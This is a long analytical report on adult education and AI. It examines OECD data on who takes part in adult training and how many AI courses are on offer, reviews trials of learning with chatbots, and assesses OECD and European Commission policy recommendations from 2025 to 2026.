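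DELTA's example of transformative practice has a similar problem. An educator works under a policy that requires all adult courses to be face to face, although some rural learners travel more than two hours each way. She discusses this with colleagues, studies the research on blended learning, collects data, designs a pilot and presents a proposal to the administration. Eventually the institution allows people to attend partly online. Her work is admirable, but it probably takes months. A tutor paid only for classroom hours would do nearly all of it unpaid, and might reasonably worry about challenging the people who decide whether to rehire her.

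DELTA contains no figures on pay, contracts or equipment, so readers cannot use it to estimate how many educators could realistically reach the later stages. The assumption probably holds for most full-time staff at well-funded colleges and fails for many volunteers and freelance tutors, who may be the only teachers some adults ever meet. In Marrakech, governments promised better working conditions, and a ministry that adopts DELTA could start by paying tutors for a fixed number of study hours. Each government could then report at the 2028 review how many hours it had paid for.

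## OECD findings on who trains and in what, 2024 to 2025

DELTA prepares people to teach adults, but in a typical year most adults in OECD countries take no training that the OECD counts. The OECD bases much of its advice about adults on two pieces of research, with data only from 2022 to mid-2024. The 2023 Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) asked people about their learning and tested their skills. A 2024 study looked for AI in government training programmes and course catalogues.

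### How the survey measures training

The OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills covered about 160,000 adults aged 16 to 65, representing 673 million people in 31 countries and economies, according to *Better skills, better jobs, better lives*, a presentation by Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills. Most of the survey's information on training comes from an interview. *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, also from the OECD, explains that a trained interviewer asked background questions and recorded the answers on a tablet, and respondents then took the skills test on their own. The European Union's two large surveys of adult learning also record who takes courses, but they don't measure how well those people read.

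Adults at Level 1 on the literacy test can understand short texts and find information on a page, but struggle with longer texts that contain distracting details. Those at Level 4 or above can evaluate long, dense texts. When the OECD compares adults with "low" and "high" literacy, it usually means those at Level 1 or below and those at Level 4 or above, leaving out Levels 2 and 3.

Interviewers asked adults about their learning over the previous 12 months. An adult counts as a formal learner if they were studying for a qualification, completed one or dropped out during that time. Interviewers also asked whether non-formal learning was related to a job. They asked separately about informal learning at work, which the participation rate excludes.

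According to its first chapter, *Where, what and how are adults learning?*, the OECD's *Trends in Adult Learning* (July 2025) covers only people aged 25 to 65 and leaves out non-formal learning unrelated to a job. UNESCO would count a 70-year-old taking a library course about cloned voices as an adult learner, but the OECD figures exclude her because of both her age and the course's subject.

### Stagnation or decline

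On average, 40% of adults took part in formal or non-formal learning in a year, ranging from 13% in Korea to 58% in Finland and Norway. Only 8% took part in formal learning, compared with 37% in non-formal learning, and about 4% did both.

Compared with the survey's first round about a decade earlier, participation rose significantly only in Estonia and Ireland, by around 5 percentage points. It fell by 26 points in Korea and 16 in Israel. EAEA's *Consultation report* (2026), which collects European adult educators' views on the OECD's study, called the stagnation in many countries worrying.

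Some of the fall may reflect a change in the survey questions. In the first round, interviewers asked about several types of non-formal training in turn, which helps people remember short events such as a half-day workshop. In 2023 they asked a single question. The OECD acknowledges that this may have lowered the reported figures and advises "extreme caution" about the trend. The EU's Adult Education Survey, which kept the detailed questions, shows participation rising from 40% to 47% over about the same period, though it also counts learning unrelated to work.

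"Stagnation" is therefore a safer description than "decline". *Lifelong Learning in Limbo*, by Meierkord, Tusz and Quintini, also uses it, reporting that the 40% had "barely changed in ten years". The evidence of a fall is better for formal learning, because the survey questions about it stayed mostly the same. Participation in formal learning dropped by more than two points on average, and no country had a significant increase. One cause may be that students now finish their degrees younger, as the survey cannot distinguish a 26-year-old who is still at university from one who has gone back.

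### Short courses and safety training

Adult training is usually brief. On average, 42% of non-formal, job-related activities lasted a day or less, and another 40% lasted between a day and a week. Only 4% took longer than a month. Among adults who trained, 38% of unemployed people spent more than a week on an activity, compared with 15% of employed people.

These figures describe one activity per person, so they do not measure how much people learn in a year. Someone who attended six one-day workshops on the same software would appear as a one-day learner. Countries where short courses are common tend to have higher participation, but the OECD doubts that such courses can support a change of occupation unless people can combine them into a qualification.

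Health and safety was the most common subject, at 18% of activities overall and 25% or more in Finland, Ireland, Italy, Norway and the Slovak Republic. Much of this training is a legal requirement. Computer and software skills made up 14%, while only about 1% of activities focused on literacy or numeracy. People could name only one main subject, so these shares exclude anything secondary, such as learning to use a scanner during a safety course. The published results had no separate category for AI, and interviews had finished by the end of 2023, when few employers had had time to organise much training on chatbots.

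### Who takes part

The OECD's *To what extent do adults participate in education and training?*, a chapter of *Education at a Glance 2025*, reports that 26% of adults with low literacy took part in learning, compared with 70% of those with high literacy. These figures cover ages 25 to 64 and include learning for any purpose. They exclude people who could complete only a short doorstep interview because of a language barrier, some of whom would probably struggle to follow an ordinary course.

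Even among graduates, 74% of those with the strongest problem-solving skills took part in training, compared with 42% of those with the weakest. Some of the weaker group may be immigrants who are highly skilled in another language, since command of the test language can affect results.

The gap is similar for job-related learning alone, at 23% and 61%, according to the OECD's *Who is missing out?*, the second chapter of *Trends in Adult Learning*. Participation also falls with age, from 51% of adults aged 25 to 34 to 43% of those aged 35 to 54 and 26% of those aged 55 to 65. The figure for the youngest group probably overstates adult learning, because it includes people finishing their first degrees.

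Older people also want less training. *Mind the skills gap*, Yanatma's Euronews article about the OECD's 2025 employment report, says that about 60% of people aged 25 to 44 wanted to train, compared with 37% of those aged 60 to 65. Lack of time was a smaller obstacle for older people than for those in mid-career. The difference in demand reflects more than personal preference. A 61-year-old may see little point in a course if her employer has no plans to use what she learns, and employers have less reason to pay for training someone who will soon retire.

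Many of these characteristics overlap, so the OECD used regression, a statistical method that estimates the link between one characteristic and training while holding others constant. Before adjusting for other characteristics, people with high literacy were 37.5 percentage points more likely to train than those with low literacy. With age, sex, parents' education and the person's own education held constant, the difference fell to about 20 points. Occupation was the strongest predictor. Even among people of similar age, education and pay, those in skilled occupations were about 22 points more likely to train than those in elementary occupations, such as cleaning and kitchen assistance.

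People's jobs strongly affect whether they get training because employers provide most of it. The OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* identifies employers' financial support as one of the strongest predictors of a country's participation rate. A cleaner with excellent reading skills may still get no training if her employer offers none.

Several of the gaps in training participation, including those by age and education, have narrowed over the decade, but mainly because participation fell further among people who used to train most, which does not help workers who train less, such as cleaners.

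### A new AI course for 1,000 adults

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults aged 25 to 65. A quarter have low literacy and, for this example, 100 have high literacy. If they follow the OECD's averages for job-related learning, 400 of them train in a year. The local college opens an AI course with 40 places and recruits in the usual pattern.

| Literacy | Adults | Train in a year | Places on the AI course | Places if every group had an equal chance |
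|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Level 1 or below) | 250 | 58 (23%) | 6 | 10 |
| Middle (Levels 2 and 3) | 650 | 281 (43%) | 28 | 26 |
| High (Level 4 or above) | 100 | 61 (61%) | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 40 | 40 |

The 100 best readers get as many places as the 250 weakest, so each of the best readers is two and a half times as likely to be on the course as each of the weakest. This can happen without the college turning anyone away. It could have advertised to the whole town and taken the first 40 people who applied.

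The pattern would persist with more training places. With 400 places, 61 of the 100 best readers would learn about AI, compared with 58 of the 250 weakest. The difference between the groups would grow even if everyone who attended benefited. Age would have a similar effect, since a 30-year-old is about twice as likely to train as a 60-year-old.

The 70% from *Education at a Glance* applies only to the strongest readers. Using it for everyone without low literacy would give the town in this example 590 learners, which is far too many.

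Even six places may be optimistic, because the usual pattern includes compulsory safety courses, which employers must give warehouse staff as well as managers. A voluntary course on AI would probably attract fewer people who find reading difficult, especially if the advertisement is a page of text. To give them ten places, the college would have to recruit differently, perhaps through literacy classes or the firms that employ the town's cleaners.

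### Counting AI courses

The OECD's *Training Supply for the Green and AI Transitions* (2024) examined how many AI courses were available to adults, using a questionnaire for governments and an analysis of course catalogues.

Twenty-one countries answered the questions on AI in 2023. The OECD counted 14 governments that paid for AI training, though its list by type of programme names only 13 countries. Nine programmes were for specialists and seven were for the general public. Fifteen countries had grants or other financial help that workers and jobseekers could spend on an AI course, but none reserved any of this help for AI.

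The OECD chose catalogues from Australia, Germany, Singapore and the United States, partly because data were available and partly because it preferred catalogues in English. Its researchers combined two earlier lists of technical terms into one of 285 keywords, then added "ChatGPT" and the names of two other language models. The OECD's *Towards a better understanding of adult training supply* counted a course as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one keyword. The researchers checked random samples for false matches and removed terms such as "bee colony", which is the name of an algorithm but also appears in courses for beekeepers.

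The results appear in the OECD's *Adult training supply to support AI adoption and use*:

| Country | Date of data | Courses in catalogue | AI-related courses | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | July 2024 | 47,560 | 2,613 | 5.5% |
| Germany | March 2024 | 3,488,651 | 82,684 | 2.5% |
| United States | November 2023 | 32,307 | 189 | 0.6% |
| Australia | 2022 academic year | 22,393 | 44 | 0.3% |

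The counts for Germany and Australia imply slightly lower shares than the OECD published, perhaps because it left out entries with missing data.

The table's figures can't be used to rank countries because they cover different kinds of courses and different dates. The Australian "courses" are units of vocational qualifications, while the American catalogue contains many full degree programmes and the German one excludes degrees. If 50 German colleges offer the same seminar, it counts 50 times. Australia's data are for 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release, so its 0.3% shows very little about how Australian colleges responded to generative AI.

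The OECD considers its figures for the share of courses with AI content a likely minimum, because a course may cover some AI without mentioning it in the description. Keyword searches can also overcount. The Australian matches include a unit on design documents for interactive games, and one match from Singapore is about energy use in factories. Both may involve AI methods, but neither would teach an office worker how to judge whether a chatbot's summary is reliable.

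### Training for specialists and for everyone else

The OECD concluded that most AI courses were for specialists who build or maintain AI systems. This would be a poor match for what workers need, because the OECD policy brief *AI and skills* reports that fewer than 1% of them need advanced AI skills such as programming or developing models.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly thin. The OECD did not sort the courses into specialist and general ones, so it inferred the balance from indirect signs, such as entry requirements. In Singapore, 29% of AI-related courses required a post-secondary qualification, compared with 19% of all courses. But 25% of AI-related courses had no entry requirement or required only primary education, also compared with 19% of all courses. Singapore seems to have had relatively many AI courses for both beginners and advanced students.

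The German examples also cast some doubt on the claim that specialists dominate. Four of the five titles the OECD lists are clearly for people who use AI, including an introduction to ChatGPT for teachers and a seminar on AI for project managers. Five titles out of more than 80,000 prove nothing about the rest, but they are a reason to wait for a proper count before accepting the claim.

### What a catalogue leaves out

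Catalogues show what providers advertise, but not whether a course ran, how good it was or, in most cases, who attended. Only the Australian data include students. In 2022, just over 1,500 of the more than three million people in vocational education there took at least one AI-related subject. Their average age was 28, compared with 35 for other students, and 30% were women. An AI course with a similar intake would help older adults even less than the one in the example.

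The study's figures could not include training that employers provide themselves, which is their biggest omission. For example, the study describes a five-week course on the basics of AI that Deutsche Telekom, a German telecommunications company with about 200,000 employees, introduced in 2023. More than 80,000 employees chose to take it. *AI and skills* reports that more than half of workers who use AI had received training paid for by their employers. That finding comes from a survey in manufacturing and finance, so it may not apply to shops or care homes.

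The share of courses doesn't show how many people take them. Hungary's free introduction to AI takes two to three hours and 300,000 people have completed it, but it could be a single entry in a catalogue. The OECD compares its 0.3–5.5% share of courses with an estimate that one in three job vacancies has high exposure to AI, and suggests that the supply of training may be too low. The suggestion is reasonable, but comparing the two figures does not establish it. *Aligning the supply and demand for training* counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores well above average on an index of how closely AI relates to its work. The index does not measure how many people need a course or how long it should be.

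The OECD's *Bridging the AI skills gap* (2025) repeats the catalogue figures from 2024 without a new count, and adds recommendations such as lower entry requirements and more courses for beginners. *AI and skills* acknowledges that data lag behind the technology, and its newest figures are from late 2024. The OECD does not appear to have repeated the catalogue count since, so its most specific numbers on AI courses were more than two years old by December 2026.

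### Low skills and low participation

Adults with weak skills train less, but the survey cannot show why, because it measured skills and recent training at the same time. People may lose skills they never practise or refresh. Adults who read poorly may avoid courses because they expect to fail, or may work in jobs that offer no training. Age or illness could affect both skills and training. The OECD suggests that low skills and low participation may reinforce each other, but states that it cannot establish causality.

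Literacy tended to fall most in countries where participation in training fell most. This comparison is inconclusive because the survey's questions changed, which makes the fall in participation uncertain, and because an ageing population could lower both literacy and participation.

Some evidence suggests the problem often starts before adulthood. Researchers in Sweden linked young adults' survey results to their school records and found that those with low grades at 15 or 16 were more likely to have weak numeracy later. A lack of adult training cannot explain those earlier grades. The study did not test whether later courses helped these people catch up, and it covered nobody over 29.

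A better test would be to offer course places at random to some of the adults who want one, then measure everyone's skills a few years later. The answer matters for government spending because more courses of the present kind should help if adults mainly lose skills through lack of training. But if weak skills keep people away, those courses will keep filling with good readers until someone addresses poor reading or whatever else stands in the way. Bahar (2025), an OECD analyst, seems to lean towards the second view in slides for a European seminar, where she recommends that low-skilled workers get basic digital training and equipment before AI literacy.

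## OECD guidance on using AI for learning, 2026

The OECD's fullest guidance on using AI for learning is the *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, which reviews research on generative AI, mostly in schools and universities (OECD, 2026). Its central claim is that people can do a task better with AI without learning any more from it. It adds that tools designed for teaching tend to work better than general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but the evidence for the second is more mixed, and hardly any of it comes from ordinary adult learners.

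In this argument, performance is the quality of an essay or a set of answers, and learning is the knowledge and skill a person gains. An educational tool is often a general language model that developers have adapted. They may retrain part of it on material such as records of good teaching, or they may only give it instructions, such as to offer hints and hold back answers. A company can write such instructions in an afternoon, so calling a product "educational" guarantees very little.

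### Practice and exam results in Türkiye

The clearest evidence for the central claim comes from a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2024) with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye. Over six 90-minute sessions, one group practised mathematics with their notes and textbook. Another group used a standard chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third used a tutoring version with instructions to avoid direct answers. All of them then took an exam without AI. The OECD reports these results:

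| Group | Practice, compared with the textbook group | Exam, compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% better | About the same |

If the textbook group had averaged 40 out of 100 in practice and 50 in the exam, the standard chatbot group would have averaged about 59 in practice and 42 in the exam, and the tutoring group about 91 and 50. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were very successful.

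Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, wrote in his editorial for the *Outlook* that students did 17% worse once they lost access, but he didn't say that this applied only to the standard chatbot. The tutoring version avoided the harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. The OECD acknowledges that this may indicate a weakness in tools labelled educational.

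### How AI help can replace effort

Smaller studies suggest why students may learn so little from producing good work. Fan and colleagues (2025) had Chinese university students revise essays they had written in English. Some worked alone, while others had help from a human expert, a checklist or a general chatbot. The chatbot group produced the best essays but gained no more knowledge than the other groups. They also put less effort into working out what the task required and judging their own work.

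Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how students sought help from an expert and from a chatbot. With the expert, students worked out what they needed, asked for it, evaluated the answer and asked again if necessary. Some chatbot users asked for a solution straight away and copied it. Researchers call this "metacognitive laziness". Metacognition is the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking.

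In the United States, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked students from five universities to write a 20-minute essay. Within an hour, 12% of those who had used ChatGPT could quote anything from their own essay, compared with 89% of those who had used a search engine or no tool. Students who wrote alone first and used AI later remembered more than those who did the reverse. This supports advising students to make an attempt before asking the chatbot, though the OECD notes that these studies have less statistical power than the Turkish trial. The ability to quote an essay is also a narrow measure of what someone has learned by writing it.

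### Where AI improved learning

Kestin and colleagues (2025) ran a two-week randomised trial in an introductory physics course at Harvard University. Students either attended an active learning class, in which they solved problems instead of only listening, or studied at home with an AI tutor that followed the same principles. The AI group learned more in less time. The effect size was 0.63, so if scores followed a normal curve, the average student in the AI group did better than about 74% of the class group. Some of the advantage may have come from studying at one's own pace, and Harvard students are probably better than most at studying alone.

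A study of a general-purpose chatbot complicates the case for special tools. De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested an after-school programme using Microsoft Copilot in nine Nigerian secondary schools. Pupils worked in pairs, and teachers showed them how to use the chatbot and what to ask. The programme had a medium-sized positive effect on learning. The OECD's account does not make clear whether the control group had extra lessons without AI. If not, the additional teaching may explain part of the gain.

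A trial in Indonesia by Darmawansah and colleagues (2025) supports the same conclusion. Students of English prepared argumentative speeches with either ChatGPT or search engines, and in both groups a script guided how students worked together. The ChatGPT group made larger gains in argumentation. But these students had used ChatGPT to map out their arguments just before speaking, so their speeches may partly reflect that help.

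Among the main experiments in the *Outlook*'s overview, only the Turkish trial compared an educational chatbot with a general one. The research therefore supports the OECD's second claim only in a more modest form, that AI helps most when someone has planned how learners will use it. That person may be a software developer, but a teacher using a general chatbot may do just as well.

### Help for tutors and teachers

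AI can also advise teachers. Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Tutor CoPilot, a Stanford University tool that suggests responses to online tutors during a session. The study included about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils from underserved communities. Pupils' pass rates rose by 4 percentage points on average. The OECD reports gains of 9 points for pupils of less experienced tutors and 7 for pupils of lower-rated tutors, with little difference for pupils of the most effective tutors. Because the tool advised the tutors and could not do the pupils' work for them, the higher pass rates are more convincing evidence of learning than better homework would be.

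The English trial measured teachers' planning time. Roy and colleagues (2024) studied 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools, some of whom received practical guidance on using ChatGPT. The guidance cut the time they spent planning lessons and resources by 31%, from 81.5 minutes a week to 56.2, with no loss of quality in the plans. This saving helps busy teachers, but it does not show that pupils learned more. The OECD also warns that teachers who hand over too much of their work to AI may stop developing their own skills. That risk is probably greatest for new teachers, who learn to plan lessons through practice.

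The OECD does not always apply its own distinction between performance and learning. It describes JeepyTA, an AI teaching assistant that gave students at an American university feedback on their essays. The share of essay assignments with top grades rose from about 64% to 95%. The OECD reasonably cites this as a sign that careful design can improve students' revisions, but the figure does not measure how well those students would write their next essay without the tool.

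### AI use in PISA 2025

The OECD's PISA tests provide much broader evidence, but they cannot show cause and effect. The 2025 results, published on 8 September 2026, cover more than 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries (The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, 2026). In OECD countries, 46% of students used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn (OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*).

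The OECD chapter *Student school life and beyond* covers four uses of AI for schoolwork: summarising a set text, researching a new topic, drafting written work and, more generally, "to help me learn". On average, 14% of students never or almost never used AI for any of these. For the three specific tasks, non-users scored higher in science than users. For general help with learning, after adjustment for social background, weekly users scored about the same as non-users, while students who used AI almost daily or only occasionally scored lower.

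The OECD's video *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use reading skills and learning* (2026) simplifies the results, saying that higher-performing students tend not to use AI. The Star's headline goes further and could easily lead readers to think that AI caused the lower scores. AI may have lowered some students' scores, but weaker students may also turn to chatbots because they find the work hard. PISA tested each student only once, so it cannot show which came first. Non-users tended to come from poorer homes, which usually goes with lower scores, so family wealth does not explain their lead.

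The results offer some support for teaching students to question AI. About six in ten students had judged the quality of AI-generated information in lessons. Among them, those who used AI to help them learn at least weekly scored slightly higher in science than those who used it less often or not at all. However, a footnote says that such lessons had no overall link with science scores after adjustment for social background, while lessons on judging online information in general did. This is weak evidence for the kind of AI literacy teaching in the OECD and European Commission's framework, though a science test is a poor way to measure its benefits.

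High-scoring countries also differ widely in how much their students use AI. Singapore and Korea have large national programmes for digital learning, and Singapore's explicitly includes AI. Students in Japan and Estonia use AI less for schoolwork and also do well, so a government could cite a successful country in support of almost any policy it already preferred.

### The European Commission's review

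The European Commission published its own review of the evidence, *Friend or foe* (2026), two weeks after the PISA results. The main distinction in its abstract is between students who engage with AI's output and add their own understanding, and those who use it "mechanically", taking what it produces at face value. The Commission associates the first habit with better learning in experiments and the second with worse.

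This agrees with the OECD, but it is not fully independent confirmation, because both organisations summarised research on the same new technology and probably relied on some of the same studies. The Commission's statement that PISA 2025 "confirmed" the result is too strong, because PISA recorded how often students used AI and for what purposes, which is only a rough guide to how carefully they thought about its answers.

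The European Commission's summary, *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026), states that educational tools generally produce better learning than general-purpose ones. It also calls for large, representative studies that follow students over several years. According to the OECD, most current findings come from very short interventions, and a chatbot that helps for two weeks may have quite different effects after two years, once the novelty has worn off or students have come to rely on it.

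The trials in Türkiye and Nigeria used GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have far surpassed. Better models make fewer mistakes, so they are less likely to mislead learners, but they can also do more of the learners' work. Nobody can tell from the older trials which effect is larger.

### What adults can take from these studies

The OECD's overview describes no experiment on how adults outside universities learn with AI. The adults in the studies it covers are mainly university students, tutors and teachers. In a British experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), people wrote short stories with or without ideas from AI. Those with AI ideas wrote more creative stories, but their stories were also more alike. The researchers did not test whether anyone had become a better writer.

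The general finding about practice probably applies to adults too, but the numbers do not. The 17% drop in exam results comes from teenagers who used ChatGPT to study mathematics for a few sessions, so it is not a reliable estimate for a 50-year-old bookkeeping student.

The problem could be smaller or larger for adults, depending on why they are studying. Someone who pays for an evening class in Spanish has little reason to avoid the exercises, but a care worker who must finish an online module at the end of a night shift has good reason to let a chatbot answer the questions, and her employer may care only about the completion certificate.

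A closed-book exam is also not always the right test for adults. An insurance clerk who will use AI at work every day may not need to write a standard letter from memory, but she does need to notice when an AI-generated letter cites the wrong policy. In a useful trial, researchers could train clerks in different ways and then count how many planted errors each group found in AI-generated letters. The main experiments in the OECD's overview did not include such a test.

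An adult who studies alone with a free chatbot is most like the students in Türkiye who had the standard chatbot, since nothing stops him from asking for the answer. He could copy some of the better designs by attempting each problem first, asking only for hints, and testing himself a week later without the chatbot. This costs nothing and fits the evidence, but it takes discipline and may be hardest for people with little experience of studying.

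Tutor CoPilot may be the most promising model for adult education, where many classes depend on volunteers and part-time tutors with little training. A similar tool could suggest to a literacy tutor how to respond when a learner keeps making the same mistake. But its developers tested Tutor CoPilot with pupils in online sessions, and a volunteer teaching in person may have neither a laptop nor time to read the suggestions.

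### Universities and their policies

In higher education, governments now focus on how institutions should manage students' use of AI, rather than whether students should use it. An OECD policy paper addressed this in July 2026. According to Media and Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*, the paper reports that 95% of British undergraduates and about 90% of German students used AI by 2025/26. Such figures include occasional users. In a German survey of more than 23,000 students that the *Outlook* cites, 94% used AI in 2025, but only 65% used it daily or weekly.

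Institutions have been slower. The paper cites a 2025 UNESCO survey in which only 19% of higher education institutions had a formal AI policy. edCentral's *UNESCO survey*, probably drawing on the same data, reports that nearly two-thirds of institutions had guidance on AI or were developing it. Both figures may be correct, because the larger one includes informal guidance and unfinished drafts.

If this was the same survey, its sample is limited in either case. UNESCO invited the holders of its university chairs and the coordinators of its UNITWIN academic networks to describe their experiences and views. These respondents may not know every policy at their universities, and, like UNESCO's 2023 survey, this one drew on UNESCO's own networks. The 2023 survey also included schools, so comparing its figure of under 10% with the 19% does not show that policies have doubled.

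In OECD's *Policies supporting responsible and systematic GenAI adoption in higher education*, the responses of governments and national bodies fall into five areas. Media and Learning gives examples of each:

1. Guidance on responsible use, as in Ireland, Australia and the United Kingdom.
2. Common approaches to legal compliance and purchasing, such as Italy's national deal with OpenAI and Australia's partnership with Anthropic.
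3. Training in generative AI, with programmes in Germany, Switzerland and South Korea.
4. Support for pilots and evidence, including an Australian knowledge hub and Dutch trials of a tool called eduGenAI.
5. Specialised tools for education, such as Ethel, a teaching assistant at the Swiss university ETH Zurich.

National purchasing deals are the most direct response to students' reliance on free personal accounts, which may expose their data and leave better tools to those who can pay. A 45-year-old part-time student would benefit on the same terms as a 19-year-old. But a deal with a large AI company may bring general chatbots into universities faster than anyone can develop or test the teaching tools that the *Outlook* favours. Adult education colleges also won't benefit unless the government includes them in the contract.

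### The OECD's recommendations to governments

On its page for the *Outlook*, the OECD (2026) makes four broad recommendations to governments and others in education. The evidence supports some parts of them much better than others.

The first is that students should develop knowledge and skills without generative AI, then with educational AI, and then with general-purpose tools. The Turkish and American studies give good reasons to keep some practice free of AI. But none of the main experiments tested the full sequence, and the Nigerian pupils learned well with a general chatbot when teachers guided them. The order is also hard to apply to adults who already use a chatbot at work when they enrol on a course.

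Governments should also encourage educational tools that draw on research about learning and that teachers and learners help to design. The results from Harvard and Tutor CoPilot support this, while the tutoring chatbot in Türkiye shows the risk of buying a tool because of its label. The call for rigorous research on whether the tools work is the best-supported part. The *Outlook* itself goes further and treats evaluation of a tool's effects as a minimum condition for adopting it. Few colleges could run a trial themselves, so ministries would have to pay for trials and publish the results.

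A third recommendation is for rules on privacy, safety, bias, transparency and suitability for different ages, in line with the OECD's 2023 guidelines. The learning experiments provide almost no evidence about such rules, but the case for them does not depend on test scores. A college should protect its students' records even if a chatbot that leaked them taught very well. The experiments cannot determine how strict the rules should be or how much they would delay useful tools.

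Finally, the OECD asks governments to give all students and teachers fair access to devices, connections, digital resources and training. The evidence is stronger for training and guidance than for access alone. The English and Nigerian trials both included guidance. In PISA, students who did not use AI were poorer on average but scored higher, so giving them chatbots would not necessarily raise their results. The OECD also doubts that access will help much without guidance. An experiment in rural Brazil found that AI could provide feedback even with minimal equipment and an intermittent connection.

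The recommendation leaves out adults who study alone. To reach them, a government would have to offer guidance outside the classroom, perhaps through public libraries or inside the chatbot.

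## OECD recommendations for adult skills and vocational training, 2025 to 2026

Advice on studying with AI is useful only to adults who have a reason and the time to study. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the OECD published reports on how governments could help more adults have both, and on how AI could help keep vocational qualifications up to date. Much of this advice assumes that AI will change most people's work more than eliminate it. That assumption was consistent with employment data in mid-2026 but looked less reliable by the end of the year.

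### Will, skills and means

The OECD's *Education Policy Outlook 2025* (2025) describes lifelong learners as people who use their "will, skills, and means" to learn in different settings. Will covers attitudes such as curiosity, persistence, and a belief that one's abilities can grow. Skills range from reading and arithmetic to planning and monitoring one's own learning. Means are external resources, which include time, money, equipment, a place to learn, and certificates that employers recognise.

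Suppose a 41-year-old forklift driver receives a training voucher because his warehouse is about to install robots. The voucher enables him to take a course, but it will not help much if he struggles with the written material or left school convinced that courses are for other people. A ministry that counted only the vouchers it issued would miss both problems.

The OECD applies this scheme to four stages of life when it expects support to have the most effect. Two are in childhood and adolescence, and the others are mid-career (about 35 to 44) and the approach to retirement (about 55 to 65). No chapter is dedicated to people aged 45 to 54, though they may have up to 20 years of work ahead of them.

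For mid-career adults, the OECD asks governments to:

- combine policies on will, skills and means instead of running them separately
- follow up short, flexible courses with guidance, so that people keep learning
- make sure that courses lead to qualifications people can take to another employer
- protect quality, fairness and personal data as training moves online
- invest in trainers and mentors, and in partnerships with employers and unions

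One of the main instruments is the individual learning account, which belongs to the worker, who keeps it after changing jobs. The OECD wants governments and employers to share the cost, with the option to train during paid hours, so that firms do not use the accounts as an excuse to spend less. It warns that accounts without guidance and quality checks may mostly benefit people who are already confident and well informed.

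For older adults, the OECD gives more weight to employers. It recommends recognising experience, making workplaces friendlier to older staff, and linking education with health and social policy. Courses should be short and relevant to people's everyday tasks. Workers aged 55 to 65 are 7 percentage points less likely to train than workers aged 25 to 34 with similar education and jobs, and 14 points less likely to learn by doing. Vouchers cannot close the gap in learning by doing, because it depends on how managers assign tasks.

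The OECD also links learning in later life to identity, purpose and companionship, which brings it closer to UNESCO's view of adult education. But most of the policies it collected for older adults still aim at participation and employment.

The whole *Outlook* covers more than 230 policies (OECD, 2025). Governments supplied much of the information by questionnaire, so the *Outlook* is a good catalogue of options but weak evidence of what works. The OECD acknowledges that information on results is often scarce. It also found that governments pay least attention to will and concentrate on means because these are easiest to change.

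That imbalance is partly defensible. Some adults have good reason not to train, such as a cleaner whose pay will stay the same after a course. The scheme could lead a government to treat this reluctance as a problem of attitude and run a motivational campaign when the course itself was not worth taking.

### What keeps adults from training

Half of adults show no desire to train, and about one in four report a barrier that prevented them from training, according to the OECD's *Helping adults overcome barriers to training*, a policy brief from June 2026. The main barriers are lack of time because of work (29%) or family (18%), and cost (13%).

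In the brief's text, these percentages describe all adults who did not train, but in the note under the chart, they describe adults who were unable to take a course they wanted. The note must be right, because the listed reasons add up to 79%, and 79% of all adults who did not train would be nearly half the adult population, about twice as many people as report any barrier.

According to the chart, work is the main obstacle for roughly 7 in every 100 adults, family for 4 or 5, and cost for 3. Making a course free would therefore remove the main obstacle for very few people. The survey probably understates the importance of money, because respondents could choose only one reason, and someone who can't afford to work fewer hours may say she lacks time. Even so, a discount would not yet matter to half the population.

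The OECD recommends different measures depending on the stage at which people give up on training. Providers and unions can reach out to people who have not yet considered it. Somos F5, a Spanish training provider, uses social media, posters and local outreach to attract women, migrants and other minorities to its technology courses. Career guidance can help people who are weighing their options to choose. Recognition of prior learning, an official assessment of what someone can already do, can shorten the course. For example, a care worker with ten years' experience might study only the parts of a nursing assistant's qualification that are new to her.

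Training leave and subsidies help people who have already decided to train. Leave deals most directly with the most common barrier, but the OECD reports that its uptake and impact are uneven, and that it needs sufficient income replacement and employers' support to reach under-represented groups. Finland allows two years of unpaid leave, which may suit an engineer with savings but not a kitchen assistant who needs this week's wages. Distance can also stop people at this stage, so an Austrian agency offers AI training in rural places such as libraries, retirement homes and fire stations.

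Once a course begins, providers can record classes and telephone people who stop attending. These measures are cheap compared with a national leave scheme. The brief draws on interviews with training providers, an online workshop and desk research, so it describes what experienced providers do but does not measure how many more people finish a course as a result. One of its examples of good guidance, an Australian service for workers over 40, had closed two years before the brief was published.

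### Seven recommendations for the AI age

The OECD published *Skills in the AI Age* on 8 July 2026. Its advice to governments is in the final chapter, the OECD's *The role of policies to shape skills for the AI age*, and covers seven areas:

| Recommendation | Main instruments | Who pays | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation skills | Better curricula and teacher training, basic courses for low-skilled adults, forecasts of skill needs | Mainly governments, sometimes with EU money | Descriptions of national programmes |
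| Lifelong learning | Training credits, modular and part-time courses, recognition of prior learning | Governments, in some schemes with learners or employers | Survey data on low participation; descriptions of schemes |
| Specialist AI skills | New degrees, short courses designed with employers | Governments and the EU | Descriptions of programmes |
| AI literacy for all | General courses, career guidance, training for trainers, partnerships with companies | Governments, sometimes with companies | A survey of 21 governments; course catalogues |
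| Employer-led training | Subsidies for fees and wages, training leave, learning accounts | Governments and employers | An economic argument; data on employers' role in training |
| Help for displaced workers | Retraining, help with finding work, unemployment insurance | Governments, sometimes with EU money | Cases from earlier industrial closures |
| Policy coordination | Joint planning by governments, employers and unions | No funder named | No separate evidence |

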